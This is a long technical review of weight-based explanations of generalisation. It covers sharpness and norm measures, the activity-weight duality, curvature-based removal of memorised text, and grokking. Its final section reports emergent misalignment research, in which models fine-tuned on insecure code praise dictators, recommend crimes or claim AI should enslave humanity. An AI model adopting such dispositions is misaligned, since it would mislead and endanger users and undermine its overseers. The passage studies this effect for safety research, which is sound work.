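Zhang and Louis also tested a measure that combines sharpness with the weight norm and is much less sensitive to training settings. But it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although test error differs greatly between them. In their tests, the only quantity that tracked the difficulty of the data was one that ignores the final weights. It is based on the probability that randomly drawn weights would fit the training labels, an idea similar to Madhow and Wang's argument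 that solutions equivalent to a small network take up most of the volume. However, it can't distinguish between optimisers, and the approximation used to calculate it leaves out feature learning.

One study got a better result from the weights by considering two properties together. Jiang and colleagues had combined sharpness and norm in a single formula, with little benefit. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formula was the problem, so they kept the two numbers separate. They predicted that a network both flatter and less complex than another would have the smaller generalisation gap, and counted how often this was wrong. They ignored pairs in which one network was flatter and the other less complex.

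They measured sharpness relative to the size of each weight, either for very small changes or for random changes about half as large as the weights. Their measures of complexity included the weight norm and an output norm, the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs. The table shows the share of wrong predictions for some of their results, with sharpness averaged over directions. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

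| Networks | Weight norm, small changes | Weight norm, large changes | Output norm, small changes | Output norm, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
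| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The size of the changes usually mattered much more than whether the researchers used the average or the steepest direction. The more successful version changed every weight by about half its value, which is serious damage, so it resembles the ablation tests that distinguished memorising networks from generalising ones. The product of spectral norms again did poorly. When it was paired with sharpness measured using small changes, 80.6% of the predictions for ResNet18 without batch normalisation were wrong. No pair of measures worked well for WideResNet without batch normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements or a third factor is needed.

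The output norm was the most reliable measure of complexity, but it isn't a property of the weights alone. Measuring it requires running the network on chosen reference inputs, so it belongs with activations in the broad sense.

Some of its success may also come from Cheng and colleagues measuring the gap in loss rather than accuracy. Suppose a network chooses the wrong one of two classes, scoring it 2 higher than the right one. The loss is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.1. Doubling all the outputs raises the loss to about 4.0, although the network makes the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues defined the gap by the share of wrong answers, which doubling the outputs wouldn't affect. The two studies therefore aren't directly comparable, and a measure that predicts the gap in loss may do less well at predicting the gap in accuracy.

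### The activity-weight duality

Feng and colleagues give an exact explanation, for one fully connected layer, of why flatness of the training loss is related to how a network handles new inputs. They show that feeding the layer a new input with its weights fixed has the same effect as changing its weights and feeding it the old input.

Let a be the activations entering the layer on a training example, a′ those on a test example, and w the weights of one neuron. The neuron computes w·a′ on the test example. We want new weights w + Δw that give the same result on the training example:

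(w + Δw)·a = w·a′

Writing Δa for a′ − a, this becomes Δw·a = Δa·w. Many shifts satisfy this equation. Any part of Δw at right angles to a makes the shift longer without affecting Δw·a, so the shortest one points along a. Its length then follows from the equation:

Δw = a (Δa·w) / ‖a‖²

Suppose a training example has activations a = (3, 4), a test example has activations a′ = (4, 4), and the weights are w = (1, 2). Then Δa = (1, 0), Δa·w = 1 and ‖a‖² = 25, so the weight shift is (0.12, 0.16). The test example gives 4 + 8 = 12 with the original weights, which is the same output that the training example gives with the shifted weights (1.12, 2.16), since 3.36 + 8.64 = 12.

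For the whole layer, the shift is ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖². This is a rank-one update that acts only on the input's component along a, like a gradient step on a single example. But no training step produces it, and it is only a way to express a difference between inputs as a difference between weights.

A layer's weights can be shifted so that a training example produces the same output from that layer as a test example does at the original weights. If every later layer depends on the input only through this layer, and both examples have the same label, the training example's loss at the shifted weights equals the test example's loss at the original weights. Feng and colleagues therefore pair each test image with the closest training image of the same class. The average difference in loss within these pairs approximates the generalisation gap. Each test image corresponds to a point near the trained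 weights, and the gap depends on how far these points spread and how steeply the loss rises towards them.

To separate the two factors, they define for each pair k an effective gradient gₖ along the shift, chosen so that gₖ·Δwₖ is the difference in loss. They split both vectors along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. In each direction n, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a term for how the two quantities vary together. The averages are close to zero because a test image is about as likely to differ from its partner in one direction as in the opposite one. This leaves

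gap ≈ Σₙ cₙ σ_g,n σ_w,n

where σ_g,n is the standard deviation of the effective gradients, σ_w,n is that of the weight shifts (which Feng and colleagues call dual weights), and cₙ is the correlation between them. In their experiments, σ_g,n rose with the Hessian's eigenvalue, so it measures sharpness. If a direction has a correlation of 0.5, a sharpness of 0.2 and a spread of 0.3, it contributes 0.03 to the gap. Halving either the sharpness or the spread halves the contribution.

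The spread itself combines weights and activations. Its total over all directions is

Σₙ σ²_w,n = Σᵢ Σₘ Σⱼ Cᵢₘ wᵢⱼ wₘⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, and C is the covariance of Δa/‖a‖ over the pairs. Doubling the layer's weights doubles the standard deviation of the shifts, but so does doubling the relative differences between test and training activations. Neither the weights nor the activations alone are enough to calculate the gap.

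This also answers the rescaling objection. If we multiply the previous layer by 10 and divide this one by 10, then in the example a becomes (30, 40), a′ becomes (40, 40) and w becomes (0.1, 0.2). The shift becomes (0.012, 0.016), a tenth of what it was, but the loss is ten times as sensitive to this layer's weights, so the product of sharpness and spread stays the same.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula mainly on small networks with two hidden layers of 30 units, trained on handwritten digits. The formula closely matched the measured gap. In one example, the ten sharpest of 900 directions accounted for about half the gap, and the many flat directions made up the rest. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.1 reduced the gap by lowering sharpness in the steepest directions, with little effect on the spread. Weight decay instead reduced the spread, mainly in flat directions, and left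 sharpness about the same.

Dropout reduced sharpness at first but kept increasing the spread, so the generalisation gap narrowed with moderate dropout and widened with more. This may explain why the weight norm was misleading when Jiang and colleagues varied dropout, since the norm reflects the larger weights but not the flatter minimum.

The formula is more useful for explaining a generalisation gap than for predicting one. Calculating the shifts requires labelled test examples, and anyone who has those can measure the gap directly. The effective gradient is also defined from the difference in loss, so part of the decomposition is true by definition. The decomposition does show that one factor follows the curvature of the training loss, the other follows the size of the weights, and common training methods affect the two differently.

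The argument also assumes that test and training data come from the same distribution and that paired activations are fairly close. If every test photograph were darker than its training partner, the differences would share a direction, so their average would no longer be near zero and the formula would omit part of the gap. Out-of-distribution tests involve this kind of systematic change in the data.

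A connection that skips the layer also breaks the equality, because it carries the test example's information past the shifted weights. In a transformer, the residual stream is such a connection and skips nearly every layer. Feng and colleagues analysed two larger image networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but only at the final layer, and the relation isn't exact for convolutional layers.

### Curvature and memorised text

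Besides comparing whole networks by their sharpness, researchers can use curvature to distinguish directions within one network's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature to separate the parts of weight matrices used to recite memorised text from the parts that support more general skills.

The full Hessian is far too large for this. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an established approximation called K-FAC, which relies on the gradient for a weight matrix being an outer product, gaᵀ, of the gradient g at its output and the activations a entering it. For a language model's usual loss, the average of products of these gradient entries approximates the Hessian, provided that the target tokens come from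 the model's own predictions. K-FAC further assumes that activations and output gradients vary independently, which gives

E[gᵢ aⱼ gₖ aₘ] ≈ E[gᵢ gₖ] · E[aⱼ aₘ]

A trillion entries thus reduce to two matrices with a million entries each, G = E[ggᵀ] for the gradients and A = E[aaᵀ] for the activations. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue γ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue κ, then the rank-one matrix uvᵀ is a direction in weight space with approximate curvature γκ. For example, if activations along v have a mean square of 4 and gradients along u have a mean square of 0.5, the approximate curvature is 2. Recorded activations provide only κ, so estimating the curvature also requires gradients, as computing a weight update does.

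Merullo and colleagues argue that directions specific to single memorised examples rank near the bottom when directions are ordered by their average curvature over a dataset, even though earlier work had found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorised examples. Suppose a direction matters for only one example in 1,000, with a curvature of 100 there and zero elsewhere. Its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that many inputs share might have a curvature of only 2 on each example, but its average is also 2.

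They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and calculated the two matrices from about 20 million tokens. In one layer, activations along the lower half of the directions were 23% stronger on memorised text than on other text. Activations along the top tenth were 26% stronger on the other text.

The researchers then removed low-curvature directions from two of the weight matrices in each of three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced exact recall from 99.9% of the passages to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which they hadn't used to tune the method, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A method trained to suppress particular memorised passages left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model worse at predicting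 ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8.

Removing small singular values from the weight matrices, which requires no activations or gradients, worked almost as well as the curvature method on this model. It reduced exact recall to 3.0% for passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. On a smaller, billion-weight version, the curvature method did better on quotations, reducing recall to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for removing small singular values. The singular values therefore contained much of the same information as the curvature, perhaps because large singular values tend to align with common activations.

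The clearest evidence about generalisation comes from a vision transformer trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, it gave the wrong label it had learned for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, whereas removing small singular values raised it only to 67.8%. The network had evidently learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but memorising the wrong labels had prevented it from doing so.

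In the language model, the edit affected some skills much more than others:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of facts. It fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but hardly changed on some of the most common relations, such as a country's largest city.

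Arithmetic is hard to classify as memorised or general. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised sums or used a precise procedure that occupies rarely used directions. Low average curvature shows that a direction matters little across the sampled text, which could be because it stores one passage or because it carries out a general procedure seldom needed for that text. Removing a stored passage has little effect on unfamiliar inputs, but removing a rarely used procedure could make the model fail on them.

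## How do weight updates during training lead to generalisation?

A trained network's weights can show what it learned, but not why training produced that solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. To find out why, researchers track how the weights change during training. They have done this most thoroughly in small networks that first memorise their training data and generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking.

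### Generalisation long after memorisation

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. Each number was a separate token with no internal structure, so a network could only learn from the equations that 5 comes after 4.

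One network trained on half of all the division equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

Smaller training sets made the delay much longer. On a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the equations in the training set, cutting the data by 1% added 40–50% to the typical time needed to generalise. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. But the division network generalised without it, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

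### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned. Their one-layer transformer read two numbers and an equals sign, "a b =", and had to output a + b modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

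The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

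which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The same steps work on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, and the second gives its sine, 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle is therefore 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, while 4 scores 0.866 and 9 scores −1.

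With 113 numbers, one frequency doesn't separate the answers well enough. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

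### How the researchers found the algorithm

The first clue was that the attention patterns and neuron activations rose and fell in regular waves when plotted against a and b. The weights were also periodic. When Nanda and colleagues broke the matrix of token vectors down into waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later layers used only five of those.

Nanda and colleagues also used the weights to find which activations mattered. They multiplied the last two matrices to get a map from the 512 neurons to the scores for the 113 answers. Almost all of this map consists of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The neurons' activations along these directions closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which showed that the network had computed the sum by that point.

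The attention patterns were easy to describe but hard to interpret without the learned weights. Each head's attention to a rather than b varied at a single frequency. In two heads, the values contained the same frequency, so multiplying them by the attention weights gave products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which the trigonometric identities require. The multilayer perceptron computed the other products.

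The remaining two heads do something simpler. If one attends to a with weight A and to b with weight 1 − A, the other does the reverse. Both have nearly the same output-value matrix M, so their combined output is

M(A xₐ + (1 − A) x_b) + M((1 − A) xₐ + A x_b) = M(xₐ + x_b)

The varying attention cancels out, and these heads just strengthen the signals for a and b. Someone who saw only their attention patterns would probably think the heads were selecting one of the two numbers.

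Ablation experiments supported this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activations along the ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed those directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing. They could also test the network on every possible input. Networks trained from other random initialisations used different frequencies but the same algorithm.

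### Progress that test accuracy doesn't show

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two measures by treating the answer scores as a function of a and b and splitting them into waves:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves that the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies remain, along with a constant. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
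- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when those waves are removed and everything else remains. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

Excluded loss and restricted loss together divide the training run into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. Training loss and excluded loss both fell, so the network was getting its answers without the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the network built the general algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although training and test loss hardly changed. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network removed what remained of the memorised solution, the weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly fell.

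The sudden improvement therefore came during the clean-up, after the algorithm had already formed. Suppose that, on a new pair of numbers, the general algorithm raises the correct answer's score by 4 while the memorising components raise some wrong answer's score by 6. The network gets the sum wrong. If these numbers gradually change to 5.1 and 4.9, it gets the sum right. Many pairs may cross this threshold at about the same time, so a smooth change in the weights can cause a jump in accuracy. (Clean-up isn't always complete, since a discarded rule may still govern unfamiliar inputs, as Li and colleagues suspected in some of their bracket models.)

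In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) later found the same order of events in 29 similar transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before.

However, neither measure was available in time to forecast the transition. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that computes excluded loss for every frequency and takes the largest, so it doesn't need the key frequencies in advance. But using it still requires assuming that the network will learn an algorithm based on waves. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when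 the transition would happen.

### Why the general solution wins

The progress measures show how one solution replaced another, but not why. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large scores from smaller weights. With weight decay, training minimises

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²

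where L_data is the ordinary loss, θ is the vector of all the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Suppose a memorising solution needs a weight norm of 20 to give correct answers a certain score, and a general solution needs only 15. Both have the same L_data, but the penalties are 200α and 112.5α. Gradient descent can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the general solution and weakening the other.

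This explains the outcome but not the delay, so Varma and colleagues add that the general solution must be slower to learn. In a simple simulation with two competing solutions, grokking occurred only when the general one was slower to learn and more efficient. When the two were learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. When the general solution was less efficient, test loss never fell. They leave open why general solutions develop more slowly in real networks.

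The theory predicts that memorising is more efficient below a critical training set size and that the general solution is more efficient above it. A memorising solution has to store each new example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. A general solution already handles new examples, so its weights should not need to change.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm did not.

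They also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on all the data and then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. The smaller set contained no new examples that could have overwritten what the networks had learned. The threshold also hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing it multiplies both penalties by the same factor. They found similar reversals on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

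Near the critical training set size, the two solutions might coexist. In 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with clear but partial generalisation, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. The theory allowed for this result but didn't strictly require it.

The critical size depended on whether the network had already generalised. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of roughly 0.7, but networks that had already generalised could keep that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. The solution a network reaches therefore depends on where training starts as well as on which solution is more efficient.

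The account only partly explains the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. It fits the result for random labels, which have no general solution to find, but their image network generalised from true labels even without weight decay, so the penalty in this formula can't explain that result. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also tend towards efficient solutions, with weight decay adding to this effect.

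### Grokking without weight decay

In *Omnigrok*, an earlier paper, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also attributed grokking to the size of the weights. They used this theory to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. However, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found networks that grokked without weight decay while their weight norm increased. They argue that grokking depends instead on how soon a network starts to change its features.

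Their argument extends the single-neuron example from the start of this report, where a training step on x changed the output on another input u in proportion to their dot product. For a whole network f with weights w, a small step on x changes the output on u by about

Δf(u) ≈ −η e K(u, x), with K(u, x) = ∇f(u) · ∇f(x)

where η is the learning rate, e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. For a single linear neuron, ∇f(x) is x, so K is the dot product again.

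In lazy training, the weights move only slightly and K stays almost constant, so the starting weights determine how each training example affects every other input. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change K, so the network learns new features and changes which inputs it treats as related. Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a network first fits its data lazily, using unsuitable features, and only later learns better ones.

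In one analysis, a two-layer network learns a quadratic function of D inputs. With fixed features, it would need on the order of D² examples to generalise, but if it learns features, it can generalise from on the order of D. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 examples with fixed features and 100 with learned ones. When the number of examples is between these amounts, the network can fit the training data long before it generalises.

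Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because smaller weight changes are enough to fit the data. As the theory predicts, a large constant lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. Lowering the constant also made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which could explain why weight norm had seemed so important.

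*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) partly reconciles the two accounts. In its analysis, a network first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards one with a smaller norm. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this transition. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise concludes that weight decay isn't necessary and that too much can prevent generalisation. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters grokked addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0.

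Kumar and colleagues used squared error for their main examples. Nanda and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, and found no grokking without regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this failure to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep reducing the cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. In the networks they studied, the updates soon pointed mostly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

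Eventually the computer can no longer represent the remaining error. If the correct answer's score is 25 higher than all the others, each wrong answer contributes e^(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Adding 112 such numbers to 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. If this happens on enough examples, the network stops learning before it generalises.

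Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. They first replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, which avoids the rounding errors. Networks then grokked without any regularisation, even as their weights grew substantially. They also removed from each gradient the part that lies along the current weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

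For example, if θ = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 2), the update uses only (0, 2). In many networks, lengthening θ just scales up the outputs, so this removes the useless part of the update. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the same direction, which would explain why it works so reliably.

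This is strong evidence about what causes the delay, but it doesn't show why the rest of the gradient leads to an algorithm that generalises. Explaining that still requires something like greater efficiency or better features. The explanation for the delay is also less relevant to squared error, because that loss increases when scores are too large.

### Do the updates forecast generalisation?

The clearest forecast uses the size of the weights. If weight decay were the only influence, each step would multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its strength, and the squared norm V would shrink by a factor of about e^(−2ηλ). Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, assume that a network generalises when V falls from its value at memorisation, V_mem, to a threshold V*. This gives

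delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

The factor κ corrects for V shrinking more slowly under the AdamW optimiser, and was about 0.24 for one-layer transformers. If η is 0.001, λ is 1 and V has to fall to a tenth of its value, the predicted delay is about 4,800 steps.

After fitting κ and V* in one setting, Truong and colleagues predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. They also held the weight norm constant or switched off weight decay in six networks as soon as these had memorised the training data. None of the six grokked, while all three unaltered networks did, so the weights evidently had to shrink for grokking to occur in this setting.

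The forecast can only be made after observing a similar network generalise. It also fails for networks that grok without weight decay, because it predicts an infinite delay for them. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the weight norm usually falls at or after the transition to generalisation, and that measures of the weights' spectrum give little warning of it. It proposes measuring how well the network's activations separate the classes instead.

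Falling rank is an example of a change that accompanies generalisation without causing it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that all of a network's weight matrices become low-rank at the same time as grokking, in image classification as well as arithmetic. To find out which comes first, Mehendale and Chopra measured effective rank, which counts the directions a matrix uses, weighting each by its strength. A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, which falls to about 1.75 if one value is three times the other.

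All 29 transformers that grokked had memorised the training data by step 250, but their test accuracy took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95%. The effective rank of the multilayer perceptron's input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. The fall began earlier, but by then test accuracy had already reached 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. Over the period measured, effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in those that only memorised.

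Imposing low rank from the start of training did not make the networks generalise sooner, as it should have if low rank caused generalisation. Limiting that matrix to 32 directions, more than twice as many as the final solution needs, left the average delay almost unchanged (14,350 steps against 14,100). Tighter limits made grokking later or less reliable, and limiting the token vectors instead prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. The limited networks had their matrix split into two factors, which changes the delay by itself, so Mehendale and Chopra compared them with networks that had the same split but no limit on rank. In a simpler network, the split alone made grokking seven to eight times faster, which could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of low rank.

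One possible early warning of grokking is the tendency of the weights to form regular waves. In tests, this tendency rose before grokking, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in five simpler networks trained on random labels.

Another group of studies looks at the updates themselves. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that 68–83% of the variation in the attention weights over training lay along a single direction. Networks without weight decay also moved mostly along one direction, though, so this doesn't clearly distinguish those that grok. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a finer measure. It takes several consecutive updates, finds their singular values σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on, and tracks the gap

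g = σ₂² − σ₃²

This gap shrank by a factor of 33 during grokking on a bracket task and by a factor of 43 on a language-like task. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), it shrank before grokking in all 18 runs with weight decay, but in only one of the 18 runs without it.

Those comparisons don't show whether the gap is a sign of grokking or just of weight decay. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes a better control group of six networks that had weight decay but didn't grok. Only one of these showed the decline, compared with all 12 that grokked. The gap therefore contains information about generalisation, at least in small networks on similar tasks.

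The meaning of the gap is much less clear. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking* interprets its decline as the updates collapsing onto one direction, while *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* interprets it as the updates spreading over several. The gap alone isn't enough to distinguish between these interpretations. If the squared singular values start at 100, 40 and 1, the gap between the second and third is 39. It falls to 1 if the values become 100, 2 and 1, which makes the updates more concentrated, but also if they become 100, 40 and 39, which makes them less concentrated. Making every update a tenth as large would also reduce the gap a hundredfold without changing the relative sizes of the singular values.

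Splitting each update into its causes is more informative. Under AdamW, an update is exactly the sum of a gradient step and a weight decay step. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) measures how much each contributes along the main update direction. On the bracket task, the gradient supplied 97.6% before grokking and 5.3% at the transition, with weight decay supplying the rest. On the language-like task, the gradient's share fell from 88.7% to 0.2%. This fits the idea that weight decay drives the clean-up once the general solution works, but the change occurs at the transition and does not forecast it.

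A forecast would also have to cover whether the improvement will last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy can fall again after very long training, in a network trained on handwritten digits without weight decay and in a transformer trained on modular addition.

### Similar transitions in language models

Language models rarely see the same text many times during pretraining, so they don't usually have a long period of perfect training accuracy. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition with new examples at every step. The model improved in sudden jumps, but training and test loss fell together. When they limited the training set to 700 examples, the model grokked. A sudden improvement in a language model therefore isn't enough to show that it has switched from memorising to generalising.

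*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B's score on a grammar test rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Its middle-layer activations changed markedly over the same period.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a delay by dividing grammar questions according to whether their phrases appeared in the training text. In models with 35 to 130 million parameters, it reports that performance improves first on seen phrases and later on unseen ones. The training text may contain other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule, so this is a looser kind of generalisation than filling gaps in a table. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) studies checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and finds that the transition starts at different times for different groups of data.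 An average over all the data could hide such changes.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also found two stages in Pythia models. The models' outputs first came to match the statistics of short phrases in the training text. This match then levelled off or declined slightly as other influences became more important.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation, meaning exact recall of particular passages, emerged together with grammatical generalisation in Pythia models, at around step 5,000. In the largest models, the weight-decay part of the updates was even slightly aligned with memorisation on average. Modular addition, where one solution neatly replaces another, may therefore be a poor guide to language models, which benefit from keeping both general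 rules and particular facts.

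## Why can a narrow fine-tuning update change behaviour broadly?

The effect of a weight update is easier to isolate in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Developers take a working model and train it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, so researchers can compare its weights and activations before and after. They can also test it on prompts unrelated to the new data.

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it, called an adapter:

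W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix contains about 26 million weights, but an adapter with r = 1 has only 10,240. This adapter is a rank-one update, like a gradient step on a single example.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes each example as a user's request for code, answered with code that has a security flaw the answer never mentions. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned models sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or asserted that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

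Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

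The most informative control kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The models apparently learned from the combination of an innocent request and a harmful answer.

Other models show the effect less clearly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a replication on nine open models in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the misalignment rate only from 0.07% to 0.68%. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original result.

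How broadly behaviour changes also depends on the form of the update. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but training all the weights on the same data did not. Full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from the direction associated with misalignment.

### A small adapter and a shared direction

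Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more reliably by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. A single rank-one adapter was enough for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which repeats this set-up, gives the adapter's scaling factor α as 256. With this scaling, the adapter can change the layer's output considerably even though it has few parameters.

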